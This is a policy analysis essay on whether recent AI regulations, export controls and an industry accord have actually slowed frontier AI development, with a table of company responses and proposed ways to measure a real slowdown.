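One objection to regulation is that it protects the largest companies. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's. Existing American laws largely avoid this problem. SB 53's heavier duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

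Informal arrangements are more likely to entrench large companies. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and smaller rivals that did not sign are not included in those meetings. If the government reviews models in private, companies with lobbyists and security-cleared staff in Washington will also get approval more easily.

Entrenchment might reduce the pressure to race, because three developers can agree to wait more easily than thirty can. But it would also concentrate power over AI in those three companies, which Buterin and others want to avoid.

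Whether rules drive work abroad, as another objection holds, depends on what triggers them. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, so a developer in California can't escape them by moving to Singapore unless it gives up its European customers. A ban on a line of research inside the United States is much easier to avoid by moving. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed. Reuters' sources also said that foreign cryptographers at American companies might lose access to their own work if the NSA's proposals took effect, which would give them a good reason to leave.

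### How much has changed so far

| Response | What companies did differently | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and the request about GPT-5.6 | Withheld models from the public for 19 and 13 days | Demonstrated for delaying releases only |
| NSA's cryptography request | Reportedly stopped some research | Partial |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | Limited access to Astra's strongest abilities | Partial |
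| Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research | Told investors | Partial |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Published frameworks and reported some incidents | Partial |
| Votes against data centres | Lost some sites | Partial |
| White House accord | Promised controls and audits | Argued until the controls exist |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Argued until January 2027 |

The release delays are the only effects here measurable in days, and they were short. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, so a delay of two or three weeks gives defenders little extra time. Nobody has shown that these responses have made developers compete less.

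Most of these rules also take effect when a company sells a model or reports an incident, so they will become less effective if companies keep their best models internal. More capable AI makes that more attractive, because a model that speeds up research is valuable even without customers. The rules most likely to remain effective are therefore those that cover internal use, such as a duty to report incidents involving unreleased models. The accord's monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so in principle it could also cover internal use.

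### What would show a real slowdown

The most useful dates are the day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees and the day it becomes available to the public. METR has already collected the internal dates at Anthropic. If the gap grows from one month to four while the company keeps producing new internal models at the same pace, regulation is delaying releases without slowing development. If the company also starts producing internal models more slowly, regulation may be slowing development too.

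Other things could cause a slowdown too, such as a shortage of chips. Researchers could allow for these by comparing developers that a rule covers with developers that it doesn't:

effect = change for covered developers − change for the others

Suppose a rule takes effect and the covered developers' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls from 14 points a year to 9, while other developers' progress falls from 14 to 12. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two declines, a loss of 3 points a year. This could understate the effect, because uncovered developers who copy the leaders would slow down along with them.

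To see whether regulation redirects development, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each company uses for safety and how much for making models more capable. METR had planned to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped the question. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire by the end of December could collect these figures every year. If the share for safety rose, and companies hadn't just relabeled existing work, that would show that the accord had changed how they develop AI.

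By late 2027, satellite images could largely settle whether local opposition has slowed data centre construction or only moved it. If construction falls in the places that voted against it and rises by as much elsewhere, the votes will have moved it. If the worldwide total falls below its earlier trend while developers still have chips and no buildings to put them in, local opposition may have slowed construction.
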